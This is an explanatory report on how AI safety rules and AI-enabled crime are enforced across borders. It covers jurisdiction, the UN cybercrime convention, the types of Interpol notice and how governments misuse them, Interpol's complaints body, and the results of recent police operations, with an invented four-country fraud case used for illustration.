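# Enforcing AI Safety Rules Across Borders: Interpol, the United Nations and National Authorities

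## What does it mean to enforce an AI safety rule across borders?

An AI safety rule is a law, treaty duty or voluntary commitment meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems or their misuse. Enforcing it means making someone comply or penalising them for breaking it. Within one country, police, regulators and courts do this. Enforcement is harder when a company develops a model in one country, a data centre runs it in another and the victims live in a third, because each country's officials have authority only on their own territory. No world body has a general power to enforce AI safety, so national authorities do nearly all the enforcing and depend on one another's help when a case crosses a border.

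### Rules that bind and rules that do not

A binding rule creates a legal duty, so a court, a regulator or another state can hold anyone who breaks it to account. Someone who ignores a non-binding rule may lose customers or goodwill but has not broken the law.

Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, written with AI in mind, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service designed to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ministers wanted the offence because offenders were taking off-the-shelf image models, training them further on abuse imagery and selling the results to other offenders, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (May 2026). UK law already banned the images but not the models. In late July 2026 the section still had no start date, and prosecutors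 cannot use it until it comes into force. Related offences cover "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, issued police guidance on these offences in October 2026, titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It sets that threshold by the computing power used in training, at more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that neglect these duties.

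The nearest example of a treaty duty is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 16 obliges each party to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. But a state normally accepts a treaty's duties by ratifying it, not just by signing it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force, so the convention did not yet bind anyone.

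Even if the convention were in force, it would bind governments and not companies. The EU declared when it ratified the convention that it would apply it to private firms through the AI Act, so a developer in Europe would still have to comply with the Act.

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct is a voluntary pledge. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued it in 2023 to guide organisations that develop advanced AI in finding and reducing risks before and after they release a system. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the code. Scholefield and colleagues note that many international AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A pledge can become binding later if a government copies its terms into a contract or a statute.

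### Three kinds of rule-breaker

Different institutions deal with a criminal who uses AI, a company that breaches a safety duty and a state that breaks an agreement.

The criminal is the most familiar of them. Fraud, hacking and blackmail are crimes in most countries whatever tool the offender uses, so police and prosecutors can often rely on laws that predate AI. They also have decades-old channels for asking foreign colleagues for help.

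A company can breach a safety duty without meaning any harm, for example by skipping a test or failing to report an accident. A regulator usually handles the matter and imposes a fine or orders the company to change something. This complicates enforcement abroad, because most arrangements for cross-border cooperation exist for crimes. The Hanoi Convention, the UN cybercrime treaty published as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025), covers the sharing of electronic evidence about the offences it lists and about "serious crimes", meaning those that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. It does not cover a missing safety report that leads only to a fine. Article 18 requires parties to make companies liable for taking part in the listed offences, but a lapse in testing is not itself one of those offences.

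When a state breaks an AI safety rule, no police force can arrest it, so other governments have to respond, sometimes through an international organisation. The model most often proposed for AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, but its powers are narrower than its reputation suggests. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the agency can inspect nuclear sites and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no authority to act against the violator. The Security Council can impose sanctions, which each member state must then carry out at home.

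AI does not have even an equivalent of the inspectorate. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause the development of a model above a set compute threshold if the risks were unacceptable. Governments have not agreed to the treaty.

### Making law for conduct abroad, and acting there

A government can pass a law about what people do in other countries, a power lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to act on the law by arresting someone, searching a building or seizing a computer. International law gives states a good deal of freedom to legislate but very little to enforce their laws outside their borders.

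The classic authority is a shipping case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could not try him unless it could point to a rule of international law allowing it.

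In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey. The judges reasoned that states are free to apply their laws to acts abroad, and to judge those acts in their own courts, unless some rule forbids it. They added that many countries treat an offence as committed on their own soil if its effects occur there, as the deaths did on the Turkish ship. But they held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it.

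Later treaties reversed the outcome of the *Lotus* judgment for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think that a state needs a real link to conduct abroad before legislating about it. But the judgment's reasoning still carries weight. In *Might contain traces of Lotus*, Csernus found that two recent international decisions relied heavily on it.

Modern statutes and treaties set out the usual links between a state and an offence. Article 22 of the Hanoi Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, and allows it to do so for offences committed by its nationals, against its nationals or against the state itself. The British image-generator offence extends to acts abroad by UK nationals and by companies formed under UK law. Once it is in force, a British man who builds such a generator in Spain could be tried in England.

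British police could not fly to Spain and take his laptop, though. An officer's powers come from the law of her own state and stop at its border. If she forced her way into a flat in Madrid, she would break Spanish law and her government would violate Spain's sovereignty. Spain could agree to search the flat for her, or to let her attend while its own officers searched it. The Hanoi Convention does not change this. Under Article 5, no party gains a right to perform in another's territory the functions that the other reserves for its own authorities, and the search powers in Article 28 cover only computers in the searching state's territory.

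Dual criminality is the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries before one helps the other. The two laws need not use the same name or category for the offence, as long as both punish the underlying conduct.

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to collect and hand over evidence. The receiving state's authorities collect the evidence under their own law.

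Extradition is the formal surrender of a person to another state to stand trial or serve a sentence. The conditions depend on the law of the state where the person is and on any applicable treaty. Some states refuse to surrender their own nationals.

Dual criminality matters more for AI than for older kinds of crime, because countries are outlawing new conduct at different speeds. Suppose section 72 is in force and English police want the sales records of someone abroad who sells models that generate abuse images. If the seller's country bans the images but not the models, it may refuse, since the seller has committed no crime there. The Hanoi Convention expressly lets it help anyway when the request is for evidence. Britain still had the same gap in late July 2026, because section 72 was not yet in force.

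### Four steps in an invented case

Enforcement has four steps: detecting a possible breach, attributing it to a person or organisation, deciding whether it broke a rule, and imposing a penalty. To see who could take each step, suppose a company in country A builds a model and skips the safety tests that A's law requires. A hosting firm in country B runs the model. A man in country C uses it to imitate the voices of people's relatives, and talks pensioners in country D into sending him their savings.

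| Country | Link to the case | What its authorities can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the developer | The company's offices, staff and test records |
| B | Home of the servers | The machines and the logs of who used them |
| C | Home of the user | The man, his devices and his bank account |
| D | Home of the victims | The victims' evidence and their payment records |

D will probably detect the fraud, because the victims or their banks will report it. The hosting firm in B or the developer in A might notice suspicious use sooner, if either monitors for it. The skipped tests are much harder to detect, because they produce no victim who knows to complain. A's regulator would have to learn of them from an audit, a whistleblower or the company's own filings, and D's regulator has no right to inspect the laboratory.

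D's police need evidence from abroad to attribute the fraud. They can trace the payments only as far as the first foreign bank. They must ask B for the usage logs, which B's authorities can order the hosting firm to produce. If the logs point to an internet connection in C, D needs C's help to find out whose it is. Interpol can carry messages and alerts between the police forces, but it cannot order anyone to hand over data. If A's company had released an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the man could have run it on his own computer. B would then have no logs, and the best evidence would be in his home in C.

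Attribution is a different problem for the company, because everyone knows who built the model but A's regulator would struggle to show that the missing tests made the fraud possible. It may be easier to penalise the company simply for not testing.

More than one country can try the criminal case. C has jurisdiction because the man acted there, and D because the harm fell there, on the same reasoning that favoured Turkey in 1927. If he is a citizen of A, A may also have a claim. Under the Hanoi Convention, these states would consult one another and consider transferring the prosecution to one country. No international criminal court has jurisdiction over ordinary fraud. A's regulator can rule on the company's skipped tests, and D's regulator could too if D has an AI law that covers foreign firms serving its residents.

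D's position is weakest at the last step. It can charge the man and issue a warrant, but only C can arrest him at home. If C neither prosecutes nor extradites him, D has to wait for him to travel. Turkey was able to arrest Lieutenant Demons because his ship docked in Constantinople. Had it turned back to France, Turkey would still have had a valid claim to try him but could not have arrested him. B can seize the servers or order the hosting firm to close the man's account, which stops that use of the model without punishing anyone. A can fine the company. D can restrict the service within its own borders and try to seize any property the company keeps there.

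C's refusal could turn the dispute into a case about a state's conduct. Suppose C and D had both joined the Hanoi Convention, and C declined to extradite the man solely because he is its citizen. Article 37 would then oblige C, if D asked, to put the case to its own prosecutors. If C ignored that duty, D could easily detect the breach and identify C as responsible, but it would have more trouble finding someone to rule on it. The convention allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice, but parties may opt out of that clause. The Dutch Treaty Database showed three ratifications in September 2026, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, and all three had opted out. Against a state like C, D would be left with diplomatic pressure and whatever trade or aid it could withhold. The question is hypothetical for now because, as the United Nations explains, the convention enters into force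 only ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

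## What can Interpol do, and where do its powers stop?

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, links the police of 196 countries but cannot arrest anyone itself. Kaşlı, who translated the organisation's data rules into Turkish, notes that it also lacks the powers to detain and search that national police have. Its staff check and pass on information and requests, and each country decides how to respond.

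Every member country runs a National Central Bureau, an office staffed by its own officials that connects its police with those of other members. The bureaus exchange messages over a secure network called I-24/7 and search shared databases, which include records of wanted people, fingerprints and stolen passports. Under Interpol's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2023), a country that enters a record remains responsible for it and can restrict which other countries see it. If a border guard's search matches a record, the bureau in the guard's country contacts the bureau that entered it.

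The General Secretariat in Lyon, France, runs the network and reviews requests. The General Assembly meets once a year, and each member has one vote. It sets the rules and approves new kinds of notice, but it cannot order a member to open an investigation or hand over a suspect.

Interpol's Constitution limits it to crime. According to Interpol's *Legal documents* page, its mandate is to help "criminal police authorities" assist one another within the limits of national laws, and to help suppress "ordinary law crimes". A regulator that supervises AI companies is not a police authority, and a National Central Bureau can give it access to Interpol's system only if it enforces criminal law, which few AI regulators do.

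AI companies can supply Interpol with information. For example, a developer might report that a customer is using its model to plan bank thefts. The Secretariat may record the tip after assessing it, and must mark its source. But Article 47 of the data rules forbids police to use such a tip as the sole basis for coercive measures, so they would need other evidence before arresting the customer.

### The notices that bear on AI

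A notice is an alert or request for cooperation, colour-coded by purpose, that the Secretariat sends to police in every member country. A country that wants to reach only some members can instead send a diffusion from its own bureau to theirs.

Police use a Red Notice to ask other countries to find a wanted person and detain them or restrict their movements pending extradition. The notice must be for an identifiable individual, so a country cannot use it against a company.

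A Purple Notice describes a criminal method, device or hiding place, or asks for information about offences. In 2022 Interpol issued one about scam centres that recruited through social media, according to CoinGeek, a digital-currency news site. If police worked out how a gang cloned the voices of victims' relatives, they could circulate the method in the same way, even if they could not yet name anyone in the gang.

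An Orange Notice warns of an imminent threat to public safety that is likely to cause serious injury or damage. CoinGeek describes a 2023 notice about fraud that relied on human trafficking. The threat can be a person, an object or a process. For an object, the rules require only that a national law enforcement authority has assessed the threat as imminent, so no suspect or charge is needed. If thieves copied a model that could guide an attack on a power grid, the country where the theft happened could probably warn every member before identifying the thieves. It would have more trouble using the notice for a slower danger, such as a model that might become hazardous after further training.

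A Silver Notice is a request for information about criminal assets, and is the first new colour of notice in more than 20 years. Interpol (2026) announced on 1 December that its General Assembly had voted unanimously in Hong Kong to make the notice permanent, after a pilot that began in January 2025. During the pilot, Interpol and its members published more than 300 Silver Notices and Diffusions, covering assets valued at $2.5 billion, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). If pensioners lost their savings to a voice-cloning fraud, their country could use a Silver Notice to look for the flat or cryptocurrency bought with the money.

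### How a Red Notice request proceeds

In the invented fraud from the previous section, a man in country C used a cloned voice to deceive pensioners in country D. Country D's police have now identified him and want him arrested.

D's bureau sends the request to Lyon. The request must identify the suspect, for instance by his name, sex and year of birth together with his fingerprints or passport details. It must also summarise the facts and state the charge, the maximum penalty and the arrest warrant it is based on. A suspect investigators know only by a username and an internet address does not qualify. D must also give an assurance that it will seek his extradition if another country arrests him.

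The Secretariat's Notices and Diffusions Task Force then carries out a legal review, and since 2018 it has also been rechecking older Red Notices, according to a factsheet on the website of the European Criminal Bar Association. During the review, bureaus can see the request in a database, with a label showing that it is not yet a notice.

Article 83 of the data rules sets the main tests. Its wording survived the Assembly's November 2025 revision, which deleted only a disused article on stolen works of art, as Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules*, report. A request normally has to meet all of these conditions:

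- The offence is "a serious ordinary-law crime". The article does not define "serious", but it excludes offences that raise controversial questions of cultural or behavioural norms, offences about family or private matters, and offences that arise from private disputes or from breaches of "laws or regulations of an administrative nature".
- If the person is wanted for trial, the maximum sentence is at least two years in prison. If the person is wanted to serve a sentence, the sentence or what remains of it is at least six months.
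- The request is of interest for international police cooperation.

Article 83 also contains two exceptions. First, the exclusion for administrative breaches and private disputes does not apply if the criminal activity aims to facilitate a serious crime, or if police suspect a connection to organised crime. Second, the Secretariat may waive the seriousness and penalty tests, after consulting the requesting bureau, if it considers the notice to be "of particular importance to international police cooperation". That waiver does not extend to the Constitution's ban on political cases.

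If the request passes, every bureau learns of the notice the same day. The country that finds the man must tell D and take whatever measures its law and treaties permit. *INTERPOL's data processing safeguards*, a guide by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, explains that each country decides what legal value a Red Notice has and that Interpol cannot compel an arrest.

The same notice can therefore lead to immediate arrest in one country and a travel ban in another (Zivla, 2026). The Law Library of Congress' *INTERPOL* (2010) found that continental European countries would generally make a provisional arrest on a Red Notice if a treaty supported it, while Australia, Britain and the United States would not. Britain has since passed a law that lets its police arrest people without a warrant at the request of a few trusted countries.

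### A fraudster, an executive and a researcher

D's request for the fraudster should pass. Fraud is an ordinary crime, and the maximum sentence is often well above two years (in England it is ten). The case is of international interest because the victims and the suspect are in different countries. The bureau would still have to describe the deception clearly, because the rules can exclude disputes about money. Interpol's *Table of decision excerpts* includes a 2019 case in which the organisation's complaints body found that a Red Notice over unfunded cheques did not comply with the rules.

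Now suppose the developer in country A never filed a safety report that A's law required, and A asks Interpol for a notice for the company's chief executive, who has moved abroad. This request would probably fail. If the law provides only for a fine on the company, as the EU AI Act does for developers of general-purpose models, the penalty test rules out a notice for the executive. A could raise the penalty to five years in prison, but the request might still fail because a duty to file a report would still look like a regulation of an administrative nature.

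Other facts about the case could make the request acceptable. If the executive withheld the report to hide sales of the model to a ransomware gang, A could rely on the exception for facilitating a serious crime. If he forged test results to win investors' money, prosecutors could charge him with fraud instead of a breach of the AI law. Otherwise, A would have to ask for the waiver and persuade the Secretariat that a missing report was of particular importance to the world's police, which might be possible after a disaster but is unlikely to work before one.

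The third request concerns a researcher who published a powerful model's parameters and whose government accuses her of endangering the state. Article 3 of Interpol's Constitution forbids it any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". Interpol has long regarded treason, espionage and similar offences against state security as political by nature. When a case has both political and ordinary criminal elements, its lawyers assess whether the political ones predominate by looking at the charge, the alleged acts, the person's status and the wider context.

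Bosnia made a comparable request for Milorad Dodik, a former separatist leader whom it accused of attacking the constitutional order. The Secretariat found that the request did not comply with Article 3, according to a statement from the Serbian interior minister's office in the Red Notice Law Journal (2026). Serbia had protested against the request, so it was not a neutral source. Still, the charge against the researcher resembles the one against Dodik, so Interpol would probably refuse a notice for her on the same grounds.

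But if she had helped a group use the model to poison a reservoir, her government could request a notice for attempted murder, which is an ordinary crime even when the attackers have political aims. Governments can also invent ordinary charges. Belarus pursued the exiled filmmaker Andrei Hnyot on fabricated tax charges, and he spent a year in detention, according to Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026). A government that wanted to silence an AI researcher could accuse her of stealing trade secrets, and reviewers in Lyon might see nothing political in the file.

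### How governments misuse notices

In July 2021, Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China in 2012, while he was changing planes in Casablanca. They acted on a Red Notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, apparently after receiving new information. China maintains that it follows Interpol's rules. The cancellation did not free Hasan, because by then the decision to release him was Morocco's. He told Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, that Morocco held him for 43 months.

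In January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked documents. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) describes them as the largest insight yet into how governments use Interpol's system against exiles. According to Amnesty International USA, Interpol's complaints body had received more complaints about Russia than about any other state and had overturned more Russian cases. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that Interpol had put extra checks on Russia's requests but quietly dropped some of those checks in 2025.

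Governments can also pursue people through Interpol without a Red Notice. Russia sent a diffusion to selected countries to seek the arrest of Igor Pestrikov, a businessman who had fled in 2022. The diffusion stayed active for two years, during which he could not rent a flat. According to JURIST, some countries trace people abroad just by sending messages through Interpol's network, which leaves the target with no notice to challenge.

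Interpol argues that abuse is rare. In a defence published by Euronews (2023), it said reviewers had refused or cancelled only 483 of 23,716 wanted-person alerts in 2021, about 2%, on human rights or neutrality grounds. In 2024 it refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions for all reasons, 54% more than the year before, according to Red Notice Monitor, a website that follows the system. Of these, Nyman Gibson Miralis list 194 under Article 3 and 111 under Article 2, which requires respect for human rights. The other 2,157 had different grounds, such as missing criteria or a country's failure to cooperate.

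These figures count only the abuses that Interpol caught, not any political cases still hidden behind ordinary charges. Outsiders can check very little, because more than nine in ten of the roughly 86,000 active Red Notices reported by JURIST are not public. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who once worked at Interpol, told Tatlow that Interpol should publish the number of notices per country and name the countries it sanctions for misuse. An Interpol spokesperson replied that its data rules forbid publishing those numbers, and that naming countries could damage cooperation against organised crime.

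Human rights lawyers expect similar trouble from the Silver Notice. Ben Keith, a London lawyer, welcomed it as a tool for tracing assets but told Tatlow that it undergoes fewer checks than a Red Notice and is harder to remove. He fears that banks will close or freeze a dissident's accounts as soon as a notice appears, which could bankrupt her before Interpol reviews it.

### How well the safeguards work

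People who object to a notice can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body with seven members. They can ask it what data Interpol holds about them and apply to have the data deleted. The Commission should answer access requests within four months and decide deletion requests within nine, although it can extend both deadlines.

The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF) received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, compared with 975 in 2017 according to the Red Notice Law Journal (2026). It also closed a record 2,717 cases, according to the *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) to the General Assembly. But the backlog was still very large, and McHenry expected delays to worsen in 2025 before new staff and software reduced them in 2026. The European Criminal Bar Association's February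 2026 report proposing reforms addressed delay first (ECBA, 2026).

In about 60% of the deletion cases it decided in 2024, the Commission found that the data broke Interpol's rules. This is not the share of all notices that are abusive, because people with strong grounds are more likely to complain, and some countries lost because they did not answer the Commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the members decide together in session, the data complied 65% of the time. Still, the figures show that the review before publication misses many defective requests.

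The Commission also cannot decide whether someone is guilty or whether either side's account of the facts is true, McHenry and Kamara explained. If a government falsely accused the AI researcher of stealing software, the Commission could consider whether the case was mainly political but could not decide whether the theft had happened. It hears no testimony and allows no cross-examination or appeal, according to the International Bar Association, though it can revise a decision in some circumstances. National bureaus often ask it to withhold information from the applicant, who then must answer allegations she cannot fully see.

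Applicants have few alternatives, because Interpol is immune from lawsuits in many places. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) argue in *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that the proposed agreement would make it easier for autocratic governments to persecute people who have sought refuge abroad. The Commission has defended its role partly by arguing that an effective remedy inside Interpol helps to protect the organisation's immunity, as McHenry told the Assembly.

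### Cooperation with the United Nations

Interpol works with the UN but is not a UN agency. In 1996 the UN General Assembly invited Interpol to attend its meetings as an observer, and it recalled that invitation in resolution 79/136, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the International Criminal Police Organization (INTERPOL)* (2024). Such resolutions encourage cooperation but do not give Interpol powers over UN members. According to Red Notice Monitor, Interpol's own Assembly urged countries in 2025 to ratify the Hanoi Convention and welcomed the convention's recognition of Interpol's role.

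Interpol's most formal link with the UN concerns sanctions. It publishes special notices that tell police in member countries which people and entities are under Security Council sanctions. Unlike a Red Notice, a special notice can name a company. If the Council ever sanctioned an AI developer, Interpol could circulate its name, but governments, not Interpol, would have to freeze its assets or block its business.

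Interpol and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) also published a *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It guides police forces that buy, build or use AI. A force considering facial recognition, for example, can work through questionnaires about its readiness and the risks to the public, and check its plans against principles such as lawfulness and fairness.

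The toolkit is voluntary and sets no duties for the companies that develop frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A police force could follow all of it while using a model whose developer had never tested whether it could help someone build a weapon. Interpol's December 2026 resolution on AI, announced at the end of the Hong Kong meeting (Interpol, 2026), addresses cybercrime and terrorism that use AI, but it does not cover model safety either.

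### What it would take for Interpol to police AI safety breaches

Governments would first have to criminalise serious breaches of AI safety rules in their own law, with maximum sentences of at least two years. They would also have to define the offences by the danger they cause rather than by failures to complete paperwork. Knowingly supplying a model that helps people make nerve agents would be much more likely to qualify under Article 83 than filing a report late.

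Britain's offence of making or supplying generators of child abuse images already has roughly this form. Its maximum sentence meets the penalty test, and few police forces would treat the conduct as an administrative matter. Once the offence is in force, Britain could plausibly obtain a Red Notice for someone who sold such a generator and fled. But the notice would be of little use until other countries had similar offences, because of dual criminality.

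Interpol could help by changing its own rules. The Assembly could add an exception for grave AI safety offences to Article 83, or create a new category of notice after hearing the Commission's opinion. The Silver Notice took almost two years to go from pilot to permanent tool, even though every country already punished the crimes behind it. A new notice for dangerous models would spread warnings faster, but it would not give police any powers beyond those they have under national law.

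A future AI inspectorate could use Interpol's network too. Interpol's data rules allow international bodies to sign agreements with it for special notices, as the UN has done for sanctions. But an inspectorate would need powers to investigate and prosecute crimes to request Red Notices, and the IAEA does not have those powers.

Interpol would still be unable to pursue breaches by states. An accusation that a government had secretly trained a forbidden model would be political, and perhaps military, so Interpol could not act on it without amending Article 3, which requires a two-thirds majority of its members. Many members would have good reason to refuse, since the article protects their own officials and citizens from politically motivated requests. Even for ordinary suspects, the Secretariat would need specialists to judge whether a model could do what a government alleged, because a government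 could easily use a vague claim about a dangerous model as a pretext for pursuing a critic.

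## What have international police operations against AI-enabled crime achieved?

Police forces working together have arrested thousands of people for online crime since 2024, shut down fraudulent websites and recovered some stolen money. It is much less clear that they have reduced AI-enabled crime. Most of the suspects allegedly committed fraud, blackmail or hacking, which people also commit without AI, and the published results rarely show which cases depended on AI.

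In The Cipher Brief's *Q&A*, Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, described how his staff prepare an operation. They ask member countries which crimes trouble them most and choose targets based on the answers. They then bring together investigators from the participating countries, usually for five days. Security companies provide training, and the investigators work through practice scenarios. At the end of the week, the companies leave and the police plan the operation. Officers then go home to investigate, and Jetton gives them most of the credit for the results. His directorate ran more than ten operations in 2025.

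### Operation Cumberland

The clearest example of an operation against AI-enabled crime began in Denmark, where in November 2024 police arrested a man who ran a website distributing child sexual abuse images he had made with AI. Users around the world paid a token sum for a password. Police from 19 countries joined the investigation that followed, with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. They made most of their arrests on 26 February 2025. When Europol announced the results two days later, police had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

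AI was essential to this offence because the images were entirely AI-generated. Europol said that investigators had struggled because many countries lacked laws on such material. In a country that banned only images of real children, a user of the site might have committed no crime.

The operation removed one supplier and exposed many of his customers, but it did not stop the supply. Anyone who lost access to the Danish site could still run an image generator at home. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and has it taken down, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better video generators probably explain much of the increase, and nobody knows how much larger it would have been without the arrests.

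### Three operations in Africa

Interpol's African operations are larger and mostly target fraud and extortion. The UK government funds the programme that supports them. The results below for Sentinel and Red Card 2.0 are from Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, and those for Serengeti 2.0 are from Interpol's August 2025 announcement.

| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered | Online infrastructure taken down |
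|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 18 African countries and the UK | 1,209 | $97.4 million | 11,432 malicious addresses, domains and servers |
| Sentinel | October to November 2025 | 19 | 574 | About $3 million | More than 6,000 malicious links |
| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 16 | 651 | More than $4.3 million | 1,442 malicious addresses and domains |

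Interpol has published two very different accounts of Serengeti 2.0. In its 2026 report, it dated the operation to early 2025, named only Angola, South Africa and Uganda as targets, and gave 120 arrests instead of 1,209. It did not explain the change, and the smaller number may be a mistake. But in the same report Interpol counts "more than 1,500" arrests in its recent operations, a total that seems to be based on the smaller number.

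The number of arrests is a poor measure of how much crime an operation disrupted. In Zambia, Serengeti 2.0 led to just 15 arrests over an investment fraud that had cost about 60,000 victims $300 million. Red Card 2.0 led to 651 arrests over scams that had cost 1,247 identified victims $45 million.

Some results helped victims directly. During Sentinel, criminals tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company in a fraud based in Senegal, and the authorities froze the destination account. In Ghana, investigators unlocked 30 terabytes of data that criminals had encrypted with ransomware, software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. Interpol calls such successes exceptional. In its survey of African police, 66% of agencies reported that ransomware victims could not recover their files.

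Police recovered about $105 million across the three operations, nearly all of it in Serengeti 2.0. Interpol estimates that cybercrime caused at least $5 billion in direct damage in Africa in 2025, so the recovered money was about 2% of one year's losses.

### How much of this crime depends on AI?

In August 2026 Interpol (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The number comes from a survey in which Interpol asked 49 African countries how often AI featured in the cybercrime cases they saw. Of the answers from the 36 countries that replied, 47% were "occasionally" and 8% were "frequently". Interpol added the two percentages and presented the total as a share of crimes.

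The total is almost certainly a share of countries. If 17 of the 36 countries answered "occasionally" and three answered "frequently", the percentages would round to 47 and 8. The survey therefore supports only the finding that police in about 20 African countries had seen criminals use AI at least occasionally. A country where AI featured in one case in fifty could have given the same answer as one where it featured in one case in five.

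Interpol also reported that between 2024 and 2025, cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributed the rise in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. It cited a Microsoft report for the losses, but the victim numbers are very close to those Interpol announced after the first Operation Serengeti in 2024 and after Serengeti 2.0. If they came from those operations, the increase shows that police identified more victims in the second operation, not that crime more than doubled.

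Another widely repeated claim is that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Interpol included it in a global fraud assessment released in Vienna in March 2026, according to the law firm Peters & Peters' summary, *INTERPOL-UNODC Global Summit and Threat Assessment* (2026). Interpol may have taken the figure from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, which had published the same ratio two months earlier. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency scammers who had paid sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much per operation as those who had not.

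That comparison measures income rather than profit, and it covers only scams that use cryptocurrency. It is good evidence that successful scammers buy AI, but weak evidence of how much AI adds to their earnings, because a large gang can more easily afford AI tools and would probably earn more than a small gang even without them.

The other figures in the fraud assessment are not specific to AI. Interpol credited the Global Anti-Scam Alliance for the estimate that fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025, which covers scams of every kind. Interpol warned that heavy under-reporting makes such losses hard to estimate, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The assessment also recorded a 54% rise in fraud-related notices and diffusions from 2024 to 2025, which may reflect more fraud, greater use of Interpol by police, or both.

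AI seems mostly to make old crimes easier. Jetton told The Cipher Brief that criminals mainly use it to make phishing emails more efficient and effective. He has also warned that chatbots and ready-made phishing services let people with little technical skill run online scams, according to Digital Watch's *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime*. The security company Bitdefender lists investment scams, romance scams and advance-fee fraud among the most common types, all of which long predate AI. In Uganda, criminals took more than $2 million by promoting a fraudulent investment with a fake video of a prominent businessman. The video made the pitch more convincing, but police could treat the scheme as ordinary fraud.

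Some of the evidence for a bigger change is weak. Interpol suggests that AI's ability to create realistic images explains a surge in sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate pictures of a victim. It cites 600,000 detections in Africa in 2025, but most of these came from a network of infected computers that sent the same kind of threat to huge numbers of people. Such a threat can work even if the sender has no pictures. Interpol also presents PromptLock, ransomware that uses AI to write its own malicious code, as an emerging strain, but acknowledges three pages later in its report that the program was still an academic concept.

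AI agents may change crime more fundamentally. Interpol warns in its fraud assessment that they can plan and carry out an entire fraud, from researching the victim to demanding the money, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). One person could then do the work of a gang, and arresting callers and website builders would do less to disrupt fraud because agents could do their jobs.

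### The Hong Kong resolution of December 2026

Interpol's General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism on 3 December 2026, the last day of its meeting in Hong Kong. *國際刑警警告人工智能助長罪案與恐怖主義* (陳, 2026), a Hong Kong news article, reports that it passed by a large majority. At a press briefing that day, Jetton said he expected cybercrime and fraud to increase as AI spread. According to *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Legal Daily, he said the proposed responses included making good use of Interpol's channels and running operations against AI-assisted crime.

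These measures extend Interpol's existing work, and taking part remains voluntary. The resolution probably resembles the one on scam centres that South Korea proposed and the Assembly adopted in November 2025. According to Interpol (2025), the scam-centre resolution's recommendations to police included sharing intelligence in real time, mounting joint operations, pursuing the gangs' money and agreeing on emergency procedures for rescuing victims.

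Officials in Hong Kong also described how police use AI themselves. In Operation Rapidstrike, investigators used a system built by the Hong Kong police to help block phishing and fake websites. In a separate counterterrorism operation, 11 countries used AI to process more than 100,000 images. They identified 6,000 images and 126 people linked to terrorist activity, and discovered an extremist group that was recruiting young people online and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia. Police were still investigating that case in December, according to Legal Daily.

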